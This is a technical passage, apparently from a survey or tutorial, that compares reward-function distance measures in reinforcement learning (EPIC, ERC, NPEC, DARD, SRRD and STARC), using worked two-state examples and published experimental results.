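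But large environments also contain far more impossible transitions. For example, a transition between two random states might move a car from one street to another in a fraction of a second. If there are 100 states and each action in a given state has only one possible outcome, 99% of the combinations of state, action and next state are impossible. With uniform distributions, the averages m(s) then consist almost entirely of rewards for impossible transitions.

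A reward function written as a formula may still give sensible values for transitions that are impossible in the environment, but a learned one has no training data for them. Wulfe and colleagues object that EPIC evaluates learned reward functions outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. These errors affect the canonical reward of every transition, including those that can occur.

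The case for ignoring the dynamics is also weakened by the fact that EPIC allows for any conceivable change in them, while most users face a much smaller set of plausible changes. A new floor can make a robot slip, for example, but it can't let the robot cross the room in one time step. As long as the coverage is broad, a small EPIC distance is reassuring even if only plausible changes matter. A large distance could mean that the rewards differ on the task itself, or only on transitions that will never occur.

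### Correlating the returns of whole episodes

No standard method existed for comparing rewards directly, so Gleave and colleagues devised two simpler distances to test EPIC against. One is episode return correlation (ERC). Researchers had already drawn scatter plots of each episode's return under a learned reward against its return under the true one. ERC summarizes such a plot as a single number, the Pearson distance between the two sets of returns.

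ERC is easy to compute and needs only episodes that an agent has produced. It would give R1 and R4 a distance of 0, since no episode contains the impossible transition. Its weakness is that shaping can change the distance. In an endless episode, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return, where s₀ is the start state. If all episodes start in the same state, this is a constant, and the correlation ignores it. If the start state varies, so does the added amount. When episodes have a fixed length, the amount also depends on the state in which they end.

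Suppose that the agent in the two-state example is equally likely to start in A or B, and then equally likely to settle in either state for good:

| Episode | Return under R1 | Return under R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts in A, stays in A | 0 | 0 |
| Starts in A, moves to B | 10 | 10 |
| Starts in B, stays in B | 10 | 0 |
| Starts in B, moves to A | 0 | −10 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.71, so ERC gives these equivalent rewards a distance of 0.38. With only the first two episodes, the correlation would be 1 and the distance 0.

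With larger potentials, the ERC distance can take almost any value. Shaping both R1 and its opposite, −R1, with a potential of 0 in A and 1,000 in B makes nearly all the variation in both returns come from the start state. The ERC distance between these opposite rewards is then 0.01. Shaping one copy of R1 with a potential of 1,000 in B and another with −1,000 produces equivalent rewards, but their ERC distance is almost 1.

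### Searching for the nearest equivalent reward

The other baseline, nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC), handles shaping and scale by searching all the rewards equivalent to R for the one closest to R', rather than computing a canonical form. It measures closeness with the Lp distance, which averages the p-th power of the absolute difference between two rewards over the coverage distribution and takes the p-th root. With p = 2, this is a weighted L2 distance.

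The search can adjust only one of the two rewards. If it could adjust both, it would shrink them both towards zero, and every pair of rewards would be at distance 0. With R' fixed, the result depends on the scale of R', so NPEC divides it by the distance from R' to the nearest reward that consists only of shaping:

NPEC(R, R') = U(R, R') / U(0, R')

Here U(R, R') is the smallest distance the search can reach, and 0 stands for the reward that is zero everywhere. The result lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 for equivalent rewards.

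NPEC can change when R and R' are swapped, because the formula treats them differently. Gleave and colleagues give an example with two states, one action and no discounting. The coverage distribution contains only transitions from a state to itself, so shaping has no effect. One reward is 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the other is 1 in both. With p = 1, halving the first reward gives 0 and 1, which differs from the second reward by 0.5 on average. But every multiple of the second reward differs from the first by at least 1 on average. U(0, R') is 1 in both directions, so dividing by it leaves these values unchanged. NPEC is therefore 0.5 in one direction and 1 in the other, so it is not a pseudometric.

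NPEC also fails to distinguish unrelated rewards from opposite ones. R can always be scaled down to almost nothing, which gives a ratio of about 1, so no pair can score higher, even if the rewards are opposites. In a three-by-three gridworld, the NPEC distances from a reward called Penalty to the others all lay between about 0.98 and 1.0, while the EPIC distances ranged from 0.66 to 1.0. NPEC and EPIC also differ for similar rewards. With p = 2, NPEC is roughly the sine of the angle between two rewards, while EPIC is the sine of half that angle. The NPEC distance between the Path and Cliff rewards is 0.55, about twice the EPIC distance of 0.27.

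In practice, the search causes the most trouble. A small gridworld allows an exact answer, but elsewhere Gleave and colleagues had to represent the potential as a neural network and improve it in small steps by gradient descent. The search worked reliably only when the scale and the constant started close to their best values, so they set these first with a simpler fit. A search that stops short of the minimum overestimates the distance. NPEC divides one such estimate by another, so the final figure can be too high or too low.

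### Tests on hand-designed rewards

Gleave and colleagues compared the three distances on reward functions they had written themselves, so they knew in advance which ones were equivalent. Outside the gridworld, they collected the transitions from an agent acting at random.

In PointMass, an agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the origin. The sparse reward is 1 when the agent is within 0.05 of the origin, and the dense reward adds a shaping term based on the distance from the origin. Each has one version with a penalty for strong acceleration and one without. The sparse and dense rewards with the penalty are equivalent, as are the two without it. A fifth reward is minus the distance from the origin.

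HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot, with rewards for running forwards or backwards. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, with rewards for running or doing backflips in either direction. These rewards, too, come in versions with and without a penalty for effort.

| Pair of rewards | EPIC | NPEC | ERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMass, first equivalent pair | below 0.001 | 0.22 or 0.58, depending on the order | 0.56 |
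| PointMass, second equivalent pair | below 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| HalfCheetah, same direction, with and without penalty | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| HalfCheetah, opposite directions | 0.94 to 1.00 | 1.08 to 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Hopper, running and backflips, same direction | 0.71 | 0.95 to 1.73 | 0.37 or 0.47 |
| Hopper, running and backflips, opposite directions | 0.71 | 0.95 to 1.65 | 0.88 or 0.93 |

The correct distance for both equivalent pairs in PointMass is 0, and only EPIC came close for both. NPEC should also give 0 in theory, so its value of 0.58 is entirely search error. In the two robot tasks, many NPEC values were above 1, although the true NPEC distance cannot exceed 1, and the 95% confidence intervals were often more than 0.2 wide. NPEC was also by far the slowest of the three to compute.

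ERC gave wrong distances in PointMass because the agent starts from random positions. It put two rewards that differ in the acceleration penalty, and so are not equivalent, only 0.11 apart, much closer than either equivalent pair. EPIC put the same two rewards 0.51 apart. ERC's confidence intervals were narrow throughout, so they did not reveal the error, and more episodes would have narrowed them further without correcting it.

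ERC gave reasonable results in HalfCheetah and Hopper, where all the rewards have similar shaping. In HalfCheetah, the direction of running affected both the ERC and EPIC distances far more than the penalty did, and the penalty affected ERC even less than EPIC. This is probably because an agent acting at random uses about the same total effort in every episode, so the penalty varies from step to step but hardly affects how returns vary.

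In Hopper, EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 for every pairing of a running reward with a backflip reward, which means that the canonical rewards were uncorrelated. Under ERC, running and flipping in the same direction were much closer than running one way and flipping the other. The difference probably arises because EPIC compares rewards on single transitions, while ERC compares totals over episodes. A robot that tumbles forwards may collect reward for running at one moment and for flipping at another, so the two totals rise together even if the rewards at each step do not.

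Gleave and colleagues conclude that ERC may be attractive in some circumstances, especially since it is easy to implement, but they advise against relying on it alone because shaping can make it misleading. This is a serious restriction for learned rewards, since the developer usually doesn't know what shaping a neural network has picked up in training and so can't tell whether a particular ERC figure is reliable.

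## DARD and SRRD, distances for realistic or scarce transitions

EPIC's averages include impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, on which a learned reward function is unreliable. Wulfe and colleagues designed DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) to average over transitions closer to ones that can occur.

Nyanhongo and colleagues designed SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance) for the harder case where the user has only a list of recorded transitions with their rewards, and no reward values for other transitions. DARD and SRRD both keep EPIC's Pearson distance and change only the canonicalisation.

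### DARD's transformation

DARD requires a transition model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. The model can be a simulator or a network trained on data. The transformed reward is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', U, Y)] − E[R(s, U, X)] − γE[R(X, U, Y)]

This formula is almost the same as EPIC's, and U is again a random action. The difference is that EPIC draws X and Y from all states, whereas here they come from the transition model. X is a state that can follow s, and Y is the state that follows s' after action U.

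Shaping still cancels. Write φ_X for the average potential of the states that follow s, and φ_Y for the average potential of those that follow s'. A shaping term F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) then contributes:

- F itself: γΦ(s') − Φ(s)
- γ times the average from s': γ²φ_Y − γΦ(s')
- minus the average from s: −γφ_X + Φ(s)
- minus γ times the average from X to Y: −γ²φ_Y + γφ_X

The sum is zero. The proof uses no property of the transition model, so DARD assigns zero distance to two rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, even when the model is bad.

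The last of the four terms still uses unrealistic transitions, because it treats Y as the successor of X when Y is a successor of s'. Suppose an agent on a line moves one step left or right at a time, and the transition being scored goes from position 0 to position 1. X is then −1 or 1, and Y is 0 or 2, so the last term includes a jump of three steps, from −1 to 2. EPIC would include jumps across the whole line. Drawing an actual successor of X would avoid the problem, but the potentials would no longer cancel, since the average potential of that successor generally differs from φ_Y.

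DARD uses more realistic transitions than EPIC but, unlike EPIC, depends on the environment. It suits cases where the dynamics will be much the same after deployment as in training.

### Tests with moving obstacles and a robot arm

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers to a random goal among moving balls, a rough stand-in for driving in traffic. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. They compared the true reward with five others:

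- **Shaped:** the true reward plus shaping based on the distance to the goal.
- **Feasibility:** the shaped reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones.
- **Regression:** a network trained to predict the shaped reward on recorded transitions.
- **Shuffled regression:** a similar network trained on recorded states with randomly chosen actions and next states, which matches the transitions that EPIC uses.
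- **Preferences:** a network trained on comparisons between stretches of behaviour, with the true return deciding which stretch was better.

They also trained a policy on each reward and measured that policy's return under the true reward. The baselines were EPIC and the Pearson distance without canonicalisation. The table gives distances from the true reward, computed on transitions from an agent acting at random and averaged over five runs of the whole procedure.

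| Reward | DARD | EPIC | Plain Pearson | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, shaped | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, feasibility | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls, shuffled regression | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 11.9 |
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, preferences | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, shaped | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 78.4 |
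| Reacher, feasibility | 0 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 83.4 |
| Reacher, shuffled regression | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 80.4 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, preferences | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 32.8 |

The two regression networks in Bouncing Balls train equally good policies, but EPIC puts one at 0.69 from the true reward and the other at 0.01. The networks differ only in that the second learned from the improbable jumps that EPIC uses. DARD gives both a small distance.

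In Reacher, the preference network led to much worse policies than the regression network, with a return of 33 instead of 82. DARD correctly gives the preference network the larger distance, 0.064 compared with 0.050, but this difference is too small to suggest such a large gap in performance. EPIC ranks the two networks in the wrong order, though the difference between its distances is small compared with the variation between runs.

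With transitions from an expert policy, DARD ranked the learned rewards in the same order, but its values for these two networks in Reacher rose to 0.25 and 0.18. DARD values are therefore comparable only if they are computed with the same coverage distribution.

Replacing the simulator with a learned transition model changed little, except in Reacher with expert data, where the same two distances fell to 0.21 and 0.14. The expert holds the tip of the arm near the target, where a tiny error in the predicted position can change whether the arm earns the bonus for reaching it. The learned model tended to overestimate movements, which put the arm's predicted position clearly outside the target zone. The networks could predict the reward more easily there, so they looked more accurate than they were.

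Errors in the transition model can hide more serious differences between reward functions. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts a collision because collisions are rare in its data. Two rewards that differ only on collisions could then appear equivalent, unless the transitions used for the comparison include collisions.

In a wider test, Wulfe and colleagues generated 128 rewards for Reacher with random weights on the distance to the target, the size of the action and the bonus for reaching the target. Small DARD distances generally went with high true returns. Much of this pattern came from one coarse difference, whether reaching the target was rewarded or penalised. Some rewards at a small distance still produced poor policies because they consisted almost entirely of the bonus, which the agent needed longer training to find.

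The two tasks suited DARD. For Bouncing Balls, Wulfe and colleagues included squared differences between positions before and after a step in the networks' inputs, because these produce large errors on large jumps. For Reacher, they lengthened the time step and added the bonus for reaching the target so that neighbouring transitions would have clearly different rewards.

DARD needs such differences because it compares each reward with the average of its neighbours. If the neighbours all have nearly the same reward, the subtraction removes most of the signal and leaves the noise in the learned reward. This happened in Point Maze, a task from the EPIC experiments with short time steps and a smooth reward. The distance between a regression network and the true reward was 0.20 under DARD and 0.01 under EPIC. When Wulfe and colleagues made the time step five times longer, the DARD distance fell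 to 0.02. Point Maze suited EPIC because the true reward doesn't depend on the next state and the network had learned to ignore it. But EPIC's figure may understate the network's error, because policies trained on the network scored −8.0, compared with −4.7 for those trained on the true reward.

### Objections to DARD

Skalse and colleagues object that DARD's transformed reward is not, in general, a shaped version of the original. Shaping adds one quantity that depends on s' and another that depends on s, but DARD's last term depends on both together. It is therefore unclear whether the transformed reward ranks policies as the original does, and whether two rewards that transform to the same reward must be equivalent. Applying the transformation twice can also give a different result from applying it once.

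They also point out that Wulfe and colleagues didn't prove a regret bound, so a small DARD distance might come with a large loss of return. Although DARD uses the dynamics, it doesn't remove S'-redistribution, which doesn't change any policy's return when the dynamics are fixed.

To show how impossible transitions affect DARD, they use a cycle of three states in which every action moves the agent to the next state. Two reward functions are zero on all these moves. On impossible transitions, one is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other is the reverse. The agent always receives zero reward under either function, so both rank all policies equally. Yet with γ = 0.9 and uniform distributions, the DARD distance between them is above 0.99.

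This example depends on the definition of DARD. Skalse and colleagues calculate the correlation over all combinations of states and actions, including impossible ones, while Wulfe and colleagues use transitions sampled from the environment. On the sampled transitions, both transformed rewards in the cycle would be zero and the distance would be undefined.

The two-state example shows that the objection holds even if every sampled transition is possible. Suppose the comparison uses only the four transitions that can occur, and the actions leading to X and Y are independent, as in Wulfe and colleagues' implementation. When s' is B, one of the four equally likely combinations in the last term is (A, stay, B), the impossible transition to which R4 gives a bonus of 4. A quarter of the bonus, multiplied by γ, is 0.9, so the bonus lowers DARD's transformed reward by 0.9 for every transition into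 B. It doesn't affect transitions into A.

For R1, the transformed reward is −0.5 for entering or staying in A and 0.5 for entering or staying in B. For R4, the values are −0.5 and −0.4. The correlation is perfect, so DARD correctly gives R4 a distance of 0. But with a bonus of 5 instead of 4, the value for B falls to −0.625, below the value for A. The correlation becomes −1 and the distance rises to 1, although the agent still can't collect the bonus.

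With the larger bonus, DARD also gives the altered reward a distance of 0 from −R1, the opposite of the true task. The best policy under −R1 is to stay in A forever, which is the worst policy under the altered reward. DARD therefore cannot bound regret, relative to the range of possible returns, when the coverage contains only possible transitions. As in this example, the transformation can also reverse the order of policies.

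Such extreme cases may be rare. The impossible transitions in DARD's last term are close to real ones, so a network is more likely to give them sensible values, and the Bouncing Balls results suggest that it often does. In Skalse and colleagues' randomly generated environments, however, DARD tracked regret only slightly better than EPIC.

### When most of the rewards are missing

Transition sparsity, as Nyanhongo and colleagues define it, means that the data contain only a minority of the transitions one could form from the recorded states and actions. This happens because the user recorded too little behaviour or because the environment rules most transitions out. On a ten-by-ten grid with four actions, an agent that can move only to neighbouring squares will see fewer than 400 of the 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, however long it explores.

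EPIC assumes that X and Y have the same distribution. In recorded data they may not, for example if every run begins in one part of the grid and ends in another. Repeating the cancellation with different distributions leaves some of the shaping behind:

γE[Φ(X)] − γE[Φ(Y)]

This residue does no harm by itself, because it is the same for every transition and the Pearson correlation ignores constants.

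EPIC's usual estimate counts missing rewards as zero, because it divides the sum of the available rewards by the number that full coverage would supply. If the data contain a fraction v of the transitions out of s, subtracting their average removes only a fraction v of Φ(s) and leaves −(1 − v)Φ(s). Similarly, if the data contain a fraction u of the transitions out of s', γ(1 − u)Φ(s') remains. These remainders vary between transitions, so they distort the correlation. When u and v are close to zero, EPIC removes almost none of the shaping.

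Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrated this with eight states, one action, γ = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for every transition. They added shaping with random potentials between −20 and 20 and estimated the canonical reward of one transition 1,000 times. The correct value is always 0. The standard deviation of the estimates was 0 with full coverage, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing. DARD and SRRD both gave steadier estimates.

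### What SRRD adds

SRRD builds its averages from six sets of states, most of which depend on the transition (s, a, s') being canonicalised:

- S₁ contains the states that follow s'.
- S₂ contains the non-terminal states that follow s.
- S₃ contains every state in which a recorded transition starts.
- S₄ contains the states that follow those in S₃.
- S₅ contains the states that follow those in S₁.
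- S₆ contains the states that follow those in S₂.

The starting point is a mixture of DARD and EPIC:

R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', U, S₁)] − E[R(s, U, S₂)] − γE[R(S₃, U, S₄)]

The first two averages are local, like DARD's, and the third covers the whole sample, like EPIC's. All three go from states to their actual successors, so the data are likely to contain the necessary rewards. But the shaping no longer cancels. If φ₁ is the average potential over S₁, and so on, what remains is

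γ²φ₁ − γφ₂ + γφ₃ − γ²φ₄

SRRD adds four more averages to remove it:

| Added term | Shaping it contributes | What it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| +γ²E[R(S₁, U, S₅)] | γ³φ₅ − γ²φ₁ | Removes φ₁ but introduces φ₅ |
| −γE[R(S₂, U, S₆)] | γφ₂ − γ²φ₆ | Removes φ₂ but introduces φ₆ |
| +γE[R(S₃, U, S₆)] | γ²φ₆ − γφ₃ | Removes φ₃ and φ₆ |
| −γ²E[R(S₄, U, S₅)] | γ²φ₄ − γ³φ₅ | Removes φ₄ and φ₅ |

The last two terms again pair states with successors of other states, so many of their rewards may be missing. But each term will have at least some rewards if the data cover the other averages. S₄ includes all of S₁, so the transitions from S₄ to S₅ include those from S₁ to S₅. S₂ leaves out terminal states so that S₃ includes all of it.

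Suppose that each method loses all the averages that don't follow actual transitions. Apart from constants, the shaping that remains is then:

- EPIC: γΦ(s') − Φ(s)
- DARD: γ²φ_Y − γφ_X
- SRRD: γ³φ₅ − γ²φ₆

Each successive method pushes the leftover shaping one step further into the future, where γ reduces it. With γ = 0.7, the larger of the two weights falls from 1 for EPIC to 0.7 for DARD and 0.49 for SRRD. The leftover terms in DARD and SRRD are also averages of the potential over several states, which usually vary less than the potential of a single state. More rounds would shrink the leftover shaping further, but Nyanhongo and colleagues stop here because each round requires more sets of states.

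Nyanhongo and colleagues also prove a theorem that ranks the three methods. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the relative error due to leftover shaping is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. This is weaker support for SRRD than it looks, because the proof uses the same worst-case leftover shaping, 2M, for all three methods. SRRD gets the lowest bound because the proof divides 2M by the largest possible canonical reward, which grows with the number of terms in the formula. They acknowledge that the ranking may not hold in practice.

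SRRD has a theoretical advantage over DARD. None of its averages depends on both s and s', so if S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution, the canonical reward equals the original reward plus a shaping term and a constant. Nyanhongo and colleagues use this to prove that regret goes to zero as the SRRD distance does. Their bound assumes access to the full reward function, which is unavailable when transitions are sparse.

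The two-state example shows the difference. These are the distances from R1 over the four possible transitions, calculated from the exact formulas with every reward available:

| Reward | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 (shaped copy) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R3 (pays for changing state) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| R4 (impossible bonus of 4) | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| R4 with a bonus of 5 | 0.74 | 1 | 0 |
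| R5 (pays 0.6 for staying in A) | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

SRRD gives R4 a distance of 0 however large the bonus is. The agent can reach both states from either one, so the bonus changes every canonical reward by the same amount. In an environment where the reachable next states depend on the current state, impossible transitions could still affect SRRD through its last two terms.

### Varying the amount of data

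To test SRRD, Nyanhongo and colleagues generated a reward function and a shaped copy on a 20-by-20 grid, with shaping terms up to five times as large as the rewards. They recorded separate samples of each, using between 1 and 2,000 runs of an agent acting at random, and measured the distance on the transitions that both samples contained. The correct distance was 0. They repeated each comparison 200 times and ran the same test in a grid version of Bouncing Balls.

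In one version of the test, the agent sometimes jumped to a random state, so coverage grew with the number of runs. SRRD approached 0 fastest, followed by DARD and then EPIC, and all three beat the plain Pearson distance. In the other version, the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, so coverage stayed below 10% regardless of the number of runs. SRRD was again clearly the best, and EPIC did barely better than no canonicalisation.

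Two changes to the estimates helped in some cases. Dividing by the number of rewards found, instead of the number full coverage would supply, generally made all three methods more accurate when data were scarce. Filling the gaps with rewards predicted by linear regression helped when the reward was a polynomial in the state and action features, but hurt when it was random or sinusoidal. SRRD still performed best with both changes.

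SRRD's values can still be far too high. Nyanhongo and colleagues used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to obtain a reward for an agent that tends to move diagonally across a 15-by-15 grid, and compared two shaped samples of that reward. The correct distance was again 0, but SRRD gave about 0.58 even with every feasible transition in the data. With samples from different policies, SRRD gave between 0.56 and 0.64, while EPIC and DARD gave between 0.63 and 0.70. Since unrelated rewards are 0.71 apart, a user who saw 0.58 would conclude that these equivalent rewards had little in common. When coverage is low, using SRRD to rank several rewards measured on similar data is safer than interpreting a single value.

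Another test added random noise to the rewards, so that they no longer differed by shaping alone. Without noise, SRRD performed best, followed by DARD, EPIC and plain Pearson. With noise up to the size of the largest reward, SRRD's lead shrank. With noise up to five times that size, all four methods gave nearly the same high distance, so canonicalisation no longer helped. A high distance is reasonable there, because most of the reward was then noise. But SRRD's advantage depends on how much of the difference between two rewards is shaping, which the user of a learned reward seldom knows.

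### Recognising agents by their rewards

All the coverage tests compared equivalent rewards, so a measure that always returned 0 would have passed them perfectly. A second set of experiments also required the distances to separate rewards that differ. Nyanhongo and colleagues recorded agents with different behaviour, computed many reward functions for each agent, and used 70% of these as labelled examples. They then used each distance to find the labelled examples nearest to each remaining reward, and assigned that reward to the most common agent among them.

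They did this in seven settings. Besides the two grid worlds, these were a simulated drone battle, the strategy game StarCraft II, human play of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the robot demonstrations in Robomimic, and the hospital records in MIMIC-IV. For the hospital records, the states were diagnoses, the actions were treatments, and the task was to identify which of five groups of illness a patient belonged to. Each setting had one hand-specified reward and three kinds of reward from inverse reinforcement learning. The table shows the average accuracy over these four, in percent:

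| Setting | Classes | Plain Pearson | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 10 | 72.9 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Bouncing Balls | 10 | 49.4 | 52.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| Drone Combat | 10 | 70.0 | 74.8 | 74.2 | 80.7 |
| StarCraft II | 10 | 72.5 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3 | 67.7 | 70.1 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
| Robomimic | 3 | 81.7 | 84.5 | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| MIMIC-IV | 5 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 60.9 |

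SRRD has the highest average accuracy in every setting, but its lead is often small. Over all 28 combinations of setting and reward, the mean accuracy is 73.6% for SRRD, 70.0% for DARD, 69.9% for EPIC and 67.3% for the plain Pearson distance. SRRD's largest lead was in Drone Combat with one of the inverse reinforcement learning methods, where it reached 78.3% and DARD, the next best, reached 65.1%. SRRD also had a clear lead on many of the hand-specified rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues had deliberately added shaping to the hand-specified rewards in the grid worlds and MIMIC-IV.

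In the significance tests, SRRD beat the plain Pearson distance in all 28 combinations, DARD in 24 and EPIC in 22. The tests treat the 200 repetitions of each experiment as independent, which probably overstates the certainty. In MIMIC-IV, for example, every repetition draws on the same 409 patients. One group contains 187 of them, so always guessing that group would be right 46% of the time.

The comparison did not include a STARC distance. Nyanhongo and colleagues considered only methods that avoid value functions, because these are costly to compute.

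## STARC, distances based on how rewards rank policies

EPIC and DARD remove shaping but not S'-redistribution, so both can assign a nonzero distance to two rewards that rank all policies in an environment the same way. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) removes both. A STARC distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies in a given environment the same way.

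Jenner, Skalse and Gleave (2022) first presented the idea behind STARC in a workshop paper, *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances*. They objected that EPIC and DARD were ad hoc designs, ignore only some of the differences they should, and go badly wrong in some settings. Gleave was also the lead author of EPIC. They proposed a general class of distances that included EPIC as a special case. Skalse and colleagues tightened the definition for STARC, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2024. EPIC no longer qualifies because it doesn't remove S'-redistribution.

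### Three choices

Every STARC distance canonicalises, normalises and measures, and the user picks a member of the family by choosing how to do each.

1. The first is a canonicalisation c. It must be linear, it may change a reward only by shaping and S'-redistribution, and it must send two rewards to the same representative exactly when shaping and S'-redistribution connect them.
2. The second is the norm n to divide by. Any norm on the canonicalised rewards will do.
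3. The third is a metric m for the final comparison. It can be any norm, or anything that stays within constant factors of one, such as the angle between two rewards.

Linearity matters because it makes c(5R) equal to 5c(R), so dividing by the norm maps R and 5R to the same point. DARD's transformation is also linear, but it fails the second requirement because it can change how a reward ranks policies.

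*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the L2 norm for the second choice and half the L2 distance for the third. As in EPIC, the resulting distances range from 0 to 1 and equal sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the two representatives. The distances below use the same scale.

A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same return. EPIC is undefined for some trivial rewards, but STARC gives every trivial reward a representative of zero. The STARC distance between two trivial rewards is therefore 0, and the distance between a trivial reward and any nontrivial reward is 0.5. In the three-state cycle where DARD gave two trivial rewards a distance above 0.99, every STARC distance is 0.

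A reward that gives no guidance is at distance 0.5 from R1, closer than R3, which is at 0.71. A learned reward, however, is almost never exactly trivial. If a network's output is nearly constant, its representative consists of small errors, which the division scales up to full size. The distance then depends on the direction of those errors.

### Value-Adjusted Levelling

The canonicalisation that Skalse and colleagues use in their experiments is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). The user fixes a policy π, which can be any policy, including one that acts at random. Let V(s) be the expected return, under the reward R, of an agent that starts in s and follows π. Then

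c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')]

The formula averages over next states S' drawn from the transition dynamics instead of using the s' on the left, so the result is the same for every s'.

The expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards is Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S') + γV(S')]. VAL therefore replaces each reward function with Q(s, a) − V(s), its advantage function for the fixed policy π. The advantage measures how much an agent gains or loses by taking a once and then following π, compared with following π throughout.

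It is easy to check that both kinds of difference disappear:

- Shaping with Φ lowers the return of every policy from s by Φ(s), so V(s) falls by Φ(s). In the formula, the reward gains γΦ(S') − Φ(s), the term −V(s) gains Φ(s), and γV(S') loses γΦ(S'). The sum is zero.
- S'-redistribution doesn't change V or Q, because both depend on the reward only through the averages r(s, a).

In the two-state example, let π choose "stay" and "move" with equal probability. Under R1 the agent earns 0.5 per step on average in either state, so V is 5 in both. Moving from A to B has an advantage of 1 − 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 0.5. Under R2, V is 5 in A and −5 in B, and the same move also has an advantage of 10 − 5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0.5.

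| State and action | R1, R2 and R4 | R3 | R5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.065 |
| A, move | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.065 |
| B, stay | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.365 |
| B, move | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.365 |

R4 has the same advantages as R1 because the agent never makes the impossible transition, so the bonus never enters an average. The STARC distance from R1 is 0 for R2 and R4, 0.71 for R3 and 0.30 for R5. R5 is therefore farther from R1 than R4 is, whereas under EPIC R4 was farther.

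The user must canonicalise both rewards with the same policy. Canonicalising R1 once with the random policy and once with the policy that always stays put gives a distance of 0.38 between R1 and itself.

V must also be calculated in the environment where the rewards are compared. Skalse and colleagues remark that V could come from a different environment, perhaps one built to make it easy to calculate. That works for removing shaping, which cancels whatever the dynamics, but not for S'-redistribution. Suppose we calculate V on the slippery floor and use it to compare rewards in the original environment. On the slippery floor the random agent does collect R4's bonus, so R1 and R4 have different values of V, and their distance comes out at 0.55 instead of 0.

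### The shortest representative

VAL maps all rewards in an equivalence class to one representative, which depends on the policy used. The minimal canonicalisation instead uses the representative with the smallest norm. Skalse and colleagues prove that exactly one such representative always exists for the L2 norm, weighted or not.

The changes that shaping and S'-redistribution can make to a reward function R form a linear subspace. The rewards equivalent to R, leaving scale aside, form a parallel copy of that subspace. The minimal canonicalisation for the L2 norm maps R to the point in this copy closest to zero. It is therefore an orthogonal projection that removes the part of R lying in the subspace.

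For R1, the minimal representative is:

- −95/181 for staying in A
- 5/181 for moving from A to B
- 95/181 for staying in B
- −5/181 for moving from B to A
- 0 for every impossible transition

Its length is 0.74. R1 itself has a length of 2, and its VAL representative has a length of 1.41 with the random policy and 20 with the policy that always stays put.

In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) had already found this construction for shaping alone. They treat shaping as the counterpart of a gradient in physics, and they also define a divergence. With equal weights, the divergence at a state is the sum of the rewards for leaving it, minus γ times the sum of the rewards for entering it. They prove that each class of rewards that differ only by shaping has exactly one member with zero divergence everywhere, and that this member has the smallest L2 norm in the class. The representative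 of R1 has zero divergence at state A, because the rewards for leaving A (counting a stay as both leaving and entering) add up to −90/181, and those for entering it add up to −100/181, which multiplied by γ = 0.9 is also −90/181.

The minimal canonicalisation is convenient for proofs because it doesn't depend on an arbitrary policy, and it also gives tighter bounds on regret. Skalse and Abate adopt it as their standard, and so does the longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). But computing the projection requires the whole table of rewards and transition probabilities, which is available only in small environments. VAL needs only an estimate of V and sampled transitions, so it is the practical choice in larger ones.

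### Dividing by the range of returns

For the second choice, the L1 and L2 norms are the simplest, but Skalse and colleagues show that the user can also divide by the range of achievable returns, max J(π) − min J(π). The best policy then earns exactly 1 more than the worst, so the difference in return between any two policies is a fraction of the full range.

The range isn't a norm on reward functions in general, because it is zero for any reward that consists only of shaping, even if the reward's values are not all zero. It is a norm on canonicalised rewards, because canonicalisation sets every trivial reward to zero everywhere.

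For an agent that starts in A, the range is 10 under R1, R2, R3 and R4. Under R5 it is 4.74, because the worst policy, moving back and forth, still has a return of 5.26. An error that lowers the return by one unit is therefore about twice as serious under R5 as under R1.

The drawback is that one has to find the best and worst policies for each reward. A planning algorithm does this quickly in a small environment, but a large environment requires training two policies per reward, which comparing rewards directly was supposed to avoid.

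### From eight dimensions to a circle

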